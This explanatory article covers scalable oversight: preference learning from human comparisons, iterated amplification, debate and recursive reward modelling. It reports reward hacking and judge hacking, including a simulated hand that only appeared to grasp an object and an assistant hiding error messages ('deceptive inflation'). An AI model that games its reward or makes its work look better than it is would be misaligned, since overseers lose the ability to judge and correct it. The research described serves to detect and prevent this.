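# Preference learning, iterated amplification and debate as ways to supervise AI systems stronger than their supervisors

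## Supervising a system that is better than you at the task

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. Most ways of training such systems rely at some point on a person who can tell good work from bad, and they go wrong when that person no longer can. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three methods relevant to the problem. In preference learning, people compare samples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns from a model that predicts their choices. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the system. In debate, two systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner.

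*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose an AI system drew up both designs, and a city official who could not have produced either has to approve one. To compare them properly, the official would have to forecast ridership, estimate construction and maintenance costs, find out which groups of riders each design serves badly, and decide how to weigh costs decades away against costs now.

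The two obvious ways to train an AI system to make the comparison instead both work poorly. A system that imitates human judgments of transit designs may copy judgments that are far from the best possible, and one that learns from how real transit systems turn out has to wait about ten years for each new piece of data. So in practice the official approves whichever design looks better, and a system trained on those approvals learns to draw designs that look better to officials.

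### Where the training signal comes from

The system being trained is a policy, a rule that turns inputs into actions or answers. The rule is stored in the adjustable numbers of a neural network, and training changes those numbers. In supervised learning, the policy learns to reproduce examples of correct output. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. This procedure works the same way whatever the reward measures, so what the policy learns depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

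For some tasks, a computer can supply the training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a policy can then improve through self-play, playing against copies of itself so that its opponent gets stronger as it does. The winner of the game is also a ground truth, a correct answer that someone can look up or compute to check a result. Christiano and his co-authors call this an "algorithmic" training signal and observe that most useful tasks lack one. People can fill the gap by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it, but some tasks are beyond what any single person can do or assess. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of designing a transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

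When designers can't get the right reward signal, they usually use a measurable proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the risk with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can collect the reward by closing its eyes. Scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking. A related failure is described by Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Under ordinary conditions, a cleaning robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

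Training can also exploit the errors of a human judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the judges approved. This is judge hacking, the kind of reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. They could do this because they had found out that the hand was empty. Judges who don't know what is wrong with a transit plan can't make a similar fix.

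### A ladder of difficulty

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a person is able to do about them.

The lowest level consists of tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A system can learn these by imitation.

At the next level of difficulty are tasks that a person cannot perform but can judge. The standard example is a backflip by a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human one. A person cannot show the robot which joints to move but can say which of two clips looks more like a backflip. OpenAI's robot learned the move from about 900 such choices. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

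On the top rung are tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. The behaviour may be too hard to follow, or an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One remedy is to train the system to point out flaws as well as to give answers. But a claimed flaw may itself be hard to assess, and the objection to it may have flaws of its own. Irving and his co-authors follow this regress to what they regard as its natural limit, a debate that goes on until the judge has heard enough to decide. (They also compare the rungs to classes of problems in the theory of computation, and the formal case for debate grows out of that comparison.)

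Their example is again Go. If AlphaZero, a DeepMind program far stronger than any beginner, proposes a move, a beginner cannot tell whether it is good. But the beginner can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends and the beginner only has to count the score. The beginner can now judge a task from the top rung, despite understanding Go no better than before. This depends heavily on the game ending in something a person can count. It is much less clear whether an argument about a transit system ends in anything comparable, and much of the later dispute over debate is about that question.

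The example also shows that a rung depends on the task, the particular person, and whatever help that person has. People can be wrong about which rung they are on. The judges of the robot hand presumably thought they could assess grasping by looking, but they couldn't from the camera's angle.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) lists as its first goal for preference learning that it handle tasks where people can recognize the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Amplification and debate are aimed at tasks where people can't reliably recognize the right behaviour without help. Their designers intended these later methods more to build on preference learning than to replace it. Preference training (reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human comparisons, also known as RLHF) needs a supply of judgments, and amplification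 and debate were ways to make those judgments better.

Both 2018 papers describe training a policy on a learned model of human judgment. People do not have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 method, and letting it decide most debates. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would learn a reward from the person who has help and then train the policy to maximize it. Their own experiments instead trained the policy to imitate the answers, so in 2018 combining amplification with a learned reward was still a plan. If these systems are built as proposed, they inherit the problems of preference learning. Even when the debate judge is excellent, the policy is trained mostly on predictions of the judge's verdicts and can exploit errors in those predictions. Amplification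 and debate differ mainly in whether the judge gets help breaking the question into parts or hears someone argue back.

### Three tests

The ideas overlap partly because Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers, from *Concrete Problems* in 2016 to the two proposals of 2018. In 2016 Amodei was at Google Brain and Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. A year later both were at OpenAI, working on preference learning with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. The 2016 paper was an attempt to turn a speculative discussion into engineering. Olah (2016) announced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, with a call to ground concerns about AI in real machine learning research.

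"Scalable oversight" is one of the five research problems in that paper, but there it has a narrower sense. Amodei and colleagues imagined a user who could judge the work well by inspecting the cleaned office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. They suggested combining a few careful inspections with many quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and having the system learn when the quick checks can be trusted. This approach assumes that careful inspection gives the right answer. By 2018 the same researchers were considering tasks that a person could misjudge even with unlimited time to inspect the work.

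A method of supervision for such tasks has to pass three tests, and passing one says little about the others.

**Is the signal accurate?** A person with the proposed help should give the right verdict, and do so more often than they would without it. The official with two transit designs fails this test at the start.

A judge who does well on ordinary answers may do very badly once a model is trained to produce answers the judge rates highly. Suppose an official judges plans written by an AI system, and one plan in a hundred is bad but looks better to the official than any good one. If the official sees a single plan picked at random, the chance that it is misleading is 1%. If the system instead drafts 500 plans and submits the one the official would rate highest, it will submit a misleading plan whenever the drafts include at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%, even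 though the official is as good a judge as before. Reinforcement learning is a more thorough search than 500 drafts, and it can find errors that no one knew the judge was making.

A learned reward can fail in the same way even when nobody is fooled directly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes experiments in which people sometimes stopped giving feedback early in training. The policy kept exploring and reached situations that no human had rated, where the model predicting human approval could overestimate it. One policy for the video game Pong hit the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of winning the point.

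These methods take human time and may reduce performance. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can watch. The 2017 preference-learning method therefore asked for human judgments on less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, and teaching it a backflip took under an hour of a person's time for roughly 70 hours of simulated practice. A model that has to use some of its capacity on being good at debate may be weaker than one trained without that constraint, and Irving and colleagues concede that this would make developers less likely to use debate. They reply that the training may not be wasted, because looking for counterarguments is a good way to think. They also argue that answers nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use, so waiting somewhat longer for a system that can explain itself would lose little if the delay is tolerable,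 but this depends on everyone being willing to wait.

The second test is the easiest for experiments to leave out. Scoring a judge on a fixed set of answers measures only its accuracy. To learn whether that accuracy lasts, researchers have to train a policy against the judge, or at least search for answers that the judge overrates.

### Building a gap on purpose

These methods are hard to test directly for two reasons. In 2018, AI was still weaker than people at most tasks, so there were few systems to test them on. That problem shrinks as AI improves. The lasting problem is that an experimenter must know the right answer to check whether a method led a judge to it, and nobody knows the answers for the tasks that matter most in the long run. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers, withhold the answers from the method under test, and use them only to mark the results. OpenAI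 did this in the first amplification experiments, with puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network.

They must also put the judge at a disadvantage, and there are two ways to do it.

In an **information gap** setup, the debaters can see material that is hidden from the judge. In the first debate experiment, two programs saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The method needs few resources, works with people or programs in any role, and lets the experimenter control the size of the gap by deciding how much to hide. The debaters must be unable to forge what they reveal, because if they could lie about a pixel, the judge would have no reliable evidence.

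In an **ability gap**, everyone sees the same material but some people are more skilled, as when a professional and a beginner look at the same Go board. Irving and his co-authors only touch on this, in recommending debates between human experts before a judge who lacks their expertise. An ability gap is closer than an information gap to what worries people about advanced AI, and the two may well give different results. A debater can close an information gap by showing the judge the decisive passage, but looking harder won't help the beginner, who can already see the whole board.

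"AI safety via debate" (2018) leaves open how far argument can close an ability gap. It gives the hopeful example of a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and has to rule on a step in a long proof. If both debaters accept the premises, the judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing what the terms mean. But the paper also notes that human reasoning routinely uses concepts that no one has managed to formalize, and a judge cannot simply check that each step of such reasoning follows the rules. Hiding part of a text from an otherwise competent reader does not create this difficulty, so success across an information gap is weak evidence that debate can overcome it.

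Experiments in which a weak judge supervises a stronger system need an answer key, so they can only use questions that someone was able to answer without the method being tested. The weak judge also stands in for a future human expert supervising a stronger machine, and the two may make different kinds of mistakes.

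## The 2017 method of learning a reward from human comparisons

Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. The formula would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score, and a simple version would probably reward something other than good eggs. But a person can watch two attempts and say which went better. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method on such comparisons. They mainly wanted it to handle tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. They also wanted it to work for users without expertise, scale to large problems and need little human feedback.

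The last two aims conflict, so people judge only a small sample of the behaviour. A network trained to predict their judgments, called the reward model, provides the reward for the rest. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from preferences, but on much simpler problems and often using hand-picked features. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

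### From clicks to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. In one, the policy acts in its environment, such as a video game, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. In another, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. The person can pick either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

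The reward model scores each moment separately, while people judge whole clips, so the method adds up the scores over a clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so P is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the gap matters. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is on the reward scale, so the researchers rescale the scores to a standard range.

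Fitting the reward model means making the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Formally, it minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if they chose clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Each choice raises the scores of moments in the preferred clip and lowers the scores of those in the other. Over many comparisons, moments that often appear in preferred clips get high scores, although nobody rated them individually.

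People sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, so the method assumes that 10% of answers are random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives the adjusted probability as 0.9P + 0.05, which turns 0.73 into 0.71. The adjustment matters more when the model is confident. If the totals differ by 10, one wrong answer produces a loss of about 10 without the adjustment and about 3 with it. The assumption may be slightly optimistic. Half of random answers are right by chance, so it implies an error rate of about 5% on clear-cut pairs, while Ibarz and colleagues observed between 5% and 10% in their human judges.

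A more basic limitation is that a choice between two clips doesn't show how much better one is than the other. Rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same choice as rewards of 10 and 100. In theory, the size of the gap can be inferred from how consistently people choose, since the formula predicts near-even choices for close pairs. But if a judge reliably picks the better clip, the choices reveal only the order. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers and must surface for air. The comparisons didn't capture how much more a full load of rescued divers was worth than shooting enemies, and partly for that reason the policy never learned to surface.

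### Choosing the questions, and continuing to ask them

The 2017 system trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. Because of the resampling, the models' predictions tended to differ where there were few comparisons. To select new comparisons, the system drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

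The evidence for this way of choosing pairs is poor, though it sounds sensible. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In the follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did no better than random choice and slowed down the updates.

Continuing to collect comparisons throughout training matters much more. At the start, people can only compare clips of the policy flailing. The endless Pong rallies arose because the feedback stopped too early. If people are still comparing clips when a policy finds such an exploit, they soon see it and vote against it, and the next update to the reward model corrects the error. In the Atari runs, the researchers collected 500 comparisons from a random policy and spread the rest over training at a declining rate. When they instead collected every comparison at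 the start, performance was poor.

Ibarz and colleagues tried a harsher version of this test by freezing the reward model from a successful run and using it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a trained reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because it found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

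McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found something similar with a simulated running robot. When the original policy practised more between rounds of questions, it performed better, but the finished reward model was worse at training a new policy. They think this probably happened because the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of good running, so the reward model had little data on the poor running of a new policy. In a toy world of two rooms, averaging five reward models removed the problem, which may be a better argument for the ensemble than its role in choosing questions. These environments were very simple, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale.

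A finished reward model works reliably only near the behaviour people have judged, and only while they are there to correct it. It is therefore a mistake to treat it as a statement of what people want that can be stored and given to the next system. Correcting the model also depends on people recognizing when a system is exploiting it.

### Results on robots and video games

The researchers tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent during training. They also blanked out the score that Atari games display, and they stopped the standard robot simulations from ending a run when the robot fell over, because an early ending reveals that falling is bad. They used both human contractors and a synthetic judge, a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward.

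On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. A person takes three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 take less than an hour. Human comparisons were usually between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the policy got useful feedback earlier. They also mention more mundane explanations, such as subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards.

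The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors were instructed to play a game for five minutes before judging it, and each game then required 5,500 comparisons, or roughly five hours of work. With synthetic answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. It caught up more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though it improved a good deal on both. Human answers mostly did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, however, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues were blunter, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Q*bert and Breakout.

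In the racing game Enduro, training on human judgments worked better than training on the true reward. A policy acting at random almost never passes another car, so it almost never scores, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing. In the follow-up, judging by something other than the score caused problems. Judges of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the policy sometimes learned to drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, judges penalized dying, which the game score ignores, and the policy became passive. The judges could see what happened in each clip, but they misjudged the combined effect of their choices over a whole game.

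The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips, and learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the clips' true total scores. In Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better. The model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could understand without a long pause.

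The method was ultimately meant to teach behaviour that has no ready-made reward. Besides the backflip, a simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro policy learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. These cases fit that aim best, but the researchers judged the behaviour themselves, and the evidence is a set of videos. The evidence that non-experts can use the method comes from the robot and Atari tasks that already had rewards. In those tasks, each result with human judges comes from a single run, while the others average three or five runs, so small differences between human and synthetic judges don't mean much.

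The result is convincing on cost, though. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. With the two costs that close, using people's time more efficiently would gain little.

### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object failed differently from the Pong policy. Anyone who saw the endless rallies could have voted against them, but people watched the hand and approved of what it did. A reward model that predicted their approval was working as intended, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have made it more confident.

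A made-up example shows why training would favour the trick. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. A real attempt succeeds half the time, and failures are obvious, so they get a reward of 0. From the camera's angle, a hand hovering in front of the object looks just like a hand holding it, and people who see either one put the chance of a real grasp at 80%. Both therefore get a reward of 0.8. A policy that tries to grasp the object averages 0.4, while a policy that hovers gets 0.8 every time. Their true values are 0.5 and 0.

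Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result of this kind. Their judge sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever clip is better on average according to that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard preference training then favours the policy that looks best to the judge. If that policy isn't actually the best, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may lead the judge to overrate it more than the best policy, as when an AI assistant hides the error messages from a failed software installation. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. Or it may perform worse in order to make a better impression, which the paper calls overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

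A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves would not be fooled, because they would know that the hand usually hovers and would give the ambiguous picture a low rating. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it would require people to already know what they are trying to find out. OpenAI's white lines instead made a real grasp look different from a fake one.

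DeepMind (2020) described the hand as an agent that "learned to fool the human evaluator", but this did not require any intent, because the training only had to reinforce movements that scored well. The example is also a single anecdote, and OpenAI published only a short clip, with no figures for how often the trick appeared or how many comparisons it took. Still, the clip shows that preference training can teach a policy to look good to the evaluator instead of doing the task, even when the policy presumably has no concept of a camera or a judge.

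### What simple, visible behaviour leaves untested

Enduro policies trained on human feedback ended up playing better than people do. In a sense, weaker supervisors trained a stronger system, but there was little or no gap in the ability that mattered, which was judging the results. A person can see a car being overtaken however well the policy drives, and the contractors never had to judge anything that five minutes of play wouldn't have taught them. Amodei told The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

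Almost everything that mattered in these tasks also happened on screen and within a second or two. Q*bert only partly met this condition, and the robot hand task did not meet it. A transit plan is even further from meeting it, because no clip of any length would show the plan's consequences.

These policies were also weak, and a stronger one may find more ways to look good to human judges. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments with hand-written rewards in which more capable policies sometimes scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. The 2017 experiments couldn't test whether the same thing happens with human judges, because they compared few policies of different strength and mostly used tasks that the judges evaluated correctly.

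In his 2023 account, Christiano writes that he had long expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, partly because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. The fixes he had in mind included iterated amplification. Like the simple version, those fixes have to learn from judgments that take a lot of effort to collect, so he wanted to get the simple version working first.

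## The 2018 method of iterated amplification

Preference learning fails when people can't tell which of two results is better. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a remedy called iterated amplification. They designed it for tasks that a person can neither demonstrate nor judge, such as making economic policy.

The method relies on people being able to split up a task that is too large for them and to do very small parts of it. OpenAI gives the example of securing a large computer network. A person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can also decide whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The person coordinates many small pieces of work like these, and the combined result becomes the training signal for the large task.

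### One round of the loop

Iterated amplification uses a person, H, to help train a model, X. H receives a question and asks a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of H and several copies of X. Supervised learning then trains X to predict the team's answer from the question alone, a step researchers call distillation. The improved X replaces the old copies, which makes the team stronger, and the cycle repeats.

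At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions that split into easy ones, X learns those answers too, and the range of questions they can handle grows. H and the copies of X together only have to do a little better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that ten copies that together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful signal. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of people. Each round adds only one step of splitting to what X can already do, so nobody has to assemble that team.

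DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learns similarly. It chooses each move with 1,600 steps of search, guided by a network, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. As *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains, a better network then makes the next search stronger. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such outside score. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the answers. With the two transit designs, H's work includes deciding which risks are acceptable and how to compare different benefits. The researchers hoped that X would learn these value judgments along with the facts.

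As in preference learning, a second model replaces the person most of the time. This human predictor learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines answers, and the predictor and X together generate X's training data. The predictor has less to learn than X because it only does these two tasks. It needs new examples from H throughout training because X's answers keep changing and the predictor has to predict how H would respond to them.

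H also doesn't need to see the whole problem. To find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H can look at small parts of it and delegate questions about even smaller parts.

### Applying a shuffle eight times

One task in the 2018 experiments uses a permutation, a rule for rearranging a set of items, like a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards. X receives the whole rule, which lists where the card in each position goes after one shuffle. It must then output where a particular card ends up after repeating that shuffle up to 63 times.

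The splitting rule halves the number of shuffles. If σ(x) is the position that a card at x moves to after one shuffle, then

σ⁸(x) = σ⁴(σ⁴(x))

Suppose the card starts at position 5. The first subquestion is where a card at position 5 ends up after four shuffles, and a copy of X answers 23. The second is where a card at position 23 ends up after four shuffles, and a copy answers 41, so the team's answer for eight shuffles is 41. For nine shuffles, the team also looks up where one more shuffle takes a card at position 41.

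Early in training, X's answers about four shuffles are useless, and so are the team's. But questions about two or three shuffles require only lookups, and the experimenters made sure that every lookup returned the correct position. X therefore learns to answer those first, then questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on. By the end, it can answer a question about 63 shuffles in one step. Using lookups alone would take 63 of them.

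### Five puzzles and a program in place of the person

The other four tasks were puzzles of the same kind. Each came in sizes from 8 to 64, and training moved on to larger sizes once X correctly predicted at least 85% of the team's answers. The last column of the table shows how often the researchers consulted H.

| Task | Question | How it splits | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* shuffles? | Ask twice about half as many shuffles | 7,000 |
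| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier variables? | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
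| Union find | What is the label of the tree that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning on the true answers, which amplification did not use. Amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. They hadn't expected it to be faster, since it is meant for tasks where nobody has the true answers.

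Amplification would require much less work from an expert than supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to H on any task. If each call or label took a person one minute, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours and ten million labels would take more than 160,000 hours. X still trained on a huge number of question–answer pairs, but the two models produced them, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Christiano wrote in 2018 that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach to building safe AI, so a factor of two is encouraging if it holds for harder tasks.

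It may not hold, because the experiments left out most of what makes real tasks hard. The biggest simplification was using a hand-written program as H. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. They also chose training questions that already covered every subquestion H might ask, whereas the designer of a real system would have to work out what those subquestions are. The experiments do show that the loop can be stable and use fairly little compute without an outside score, provided someone supplies a good way to split the questions.

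### Hugh and his copies

Christiano had described the ideal behind the loop in January 2016, in a post that he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment.

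Nobody can build HCH, because it requires perfect imitation and an unlimited number of copies. A buildable version would use an algorithm to predict what a person would say after consulting that algorithm's own predictions. Christiano pointed out that such a system can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and he suspected it would be less capable.

Readers of the republished post asked how the process ends. Richard Kennaway observed that if Hugh just passes each question to the machine, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the rest into smaller and smaller ones, until someone can answer them.

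If the questions don't get smaller, more than one machine can fit the definition of HCH. A commenter called cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always gave this answer would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that such solutions can exist and that ruling them out would take extra work. The shortest-path experiment has a mild form of the problem, because H finds the first step of a route by asking X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, from X or at random, and keeps whichever seems closer to the goal. H can still exclude many wrong answers by checking whether a candidate is next to the starting point.

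It is also hard to say how much HCH could achieve with limited resources. Christiano was asked about ten levels of people, where each person thinks for one day and puts ten questions to the next level. He guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. Together, they would think for about 1.1 billion days, or three million years. In reply, cousin_it said that one day isn't even enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

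### Training on assisted judgments

The copies can also help a person judge work instead of producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed one such method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first train a model on a simple task by giving it feedback in the usual way. That model then helps them evaluate a second model on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

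The main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so assistant models summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs even if they couldn't write a good novel, so they can also train the assistants.

Leike and colleagues consider this a form of iterated amplification in which the model maximizes the team's approval instead of imitating its answers. The model can therefore find answers the team would not have thought of, but it can also exploit anything the team fails to check, so the list of things to evaluate has to be complete. If the assistants check plot and prose but nobody checks whether the story is copied from another book, training does not discourage the model from copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having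 one model propose the list and another look for omissions.

They also assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They admit that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but argue that it holds if the model has to explain its answer. Requiring an explanation helps only if people can recognize a bad one.

### Does hard thinking split into small pieces?

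Amplification works only if a person working with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that human organizations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because the copies don't have conflicting interests and can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that this would be enough. In a 2018 critique, to which Christiano added replies, Yudkowsky imagined workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without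 calculus use the technique in a design. He suspected that the workers could succeed only by carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood.

Christiano answered that they should run the experiment, although machine learning at the time was far from able to invent new algorithms. He expected that such a system could do things that looked even harder to him. He thought they disagreed about whether thinking can be broken into parts at all, and hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Researchers have since tried this with people and with language models.

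The 2018 paper offers a different defence, that it is acceptable for the splitting to be very inefficient because X can learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. This is a good answer to worries about inefficiency. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because X learns its shortcuts from the team's answers, and the team has to find those answers by splitting the problem into pieces.

Yudkowsky also argued that much of what makes people intelligent never appears in words. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't develop an intuition by playing it lacks something important, and written subquestions might leave that out.

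### Errors that add up

Suppose a question takes 63 steps, such as looking up each of 63 shuffles, and each step is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the chance of a right answer is 0.99^63, or 53%.

The permutation experiment shows a mild version of this. At each level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than X was at the next easier level, because it needed several correct answers from X for each of its own. X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The losses were small, but the conditions were favourable, with lookups that were never wrong.

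An obvious remedy is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this cuts the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.03% and raises the chance of getting all 63 steps right to 98%. But copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, and many questions have more than one acceptable answer, so three acceptable answers may all differ. In 2016, Christiano had proposed that three agents discuss their suggestions before voting on them. This works only if good agents can recognize good suggestions and no bad agent is much cleverer than the others. He thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if nothing like this worked. Leike and colleagues likewise left open whether one model's errors would grow when the next was trained.

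### Does the copy keep the aims of the original?

A system of well-meaning assistants may pursue a goal that none of them wants, even if the answers are accurate. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants decides that more views would help. Another group, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the number by counting every view three times.

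Yudkowsky compared the problem to a crowd of good people who each carry out one step of a computer program. He said their goodness would have no effect on what the program does, because none of them can see what it is for. Christiano replied that misbehaviour comes from specific pressures in training, and that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without adding new pressures, and repeat. He agreed that this would fail if the combined system began optimizing for the wrong thing.

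They also discussed how closely X has to imitate the person. Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation, since a perfect copy of a decent person would have that person's aims. But he thought exact imitation would take more ability than the person has, just as a human imitating a pocket calculator would need its abilities as well as their own. An inexact copy might differ from the person in ways that nobody can see. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes as requested but also makes the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals, which testing whether it solves cubes would never reveal.

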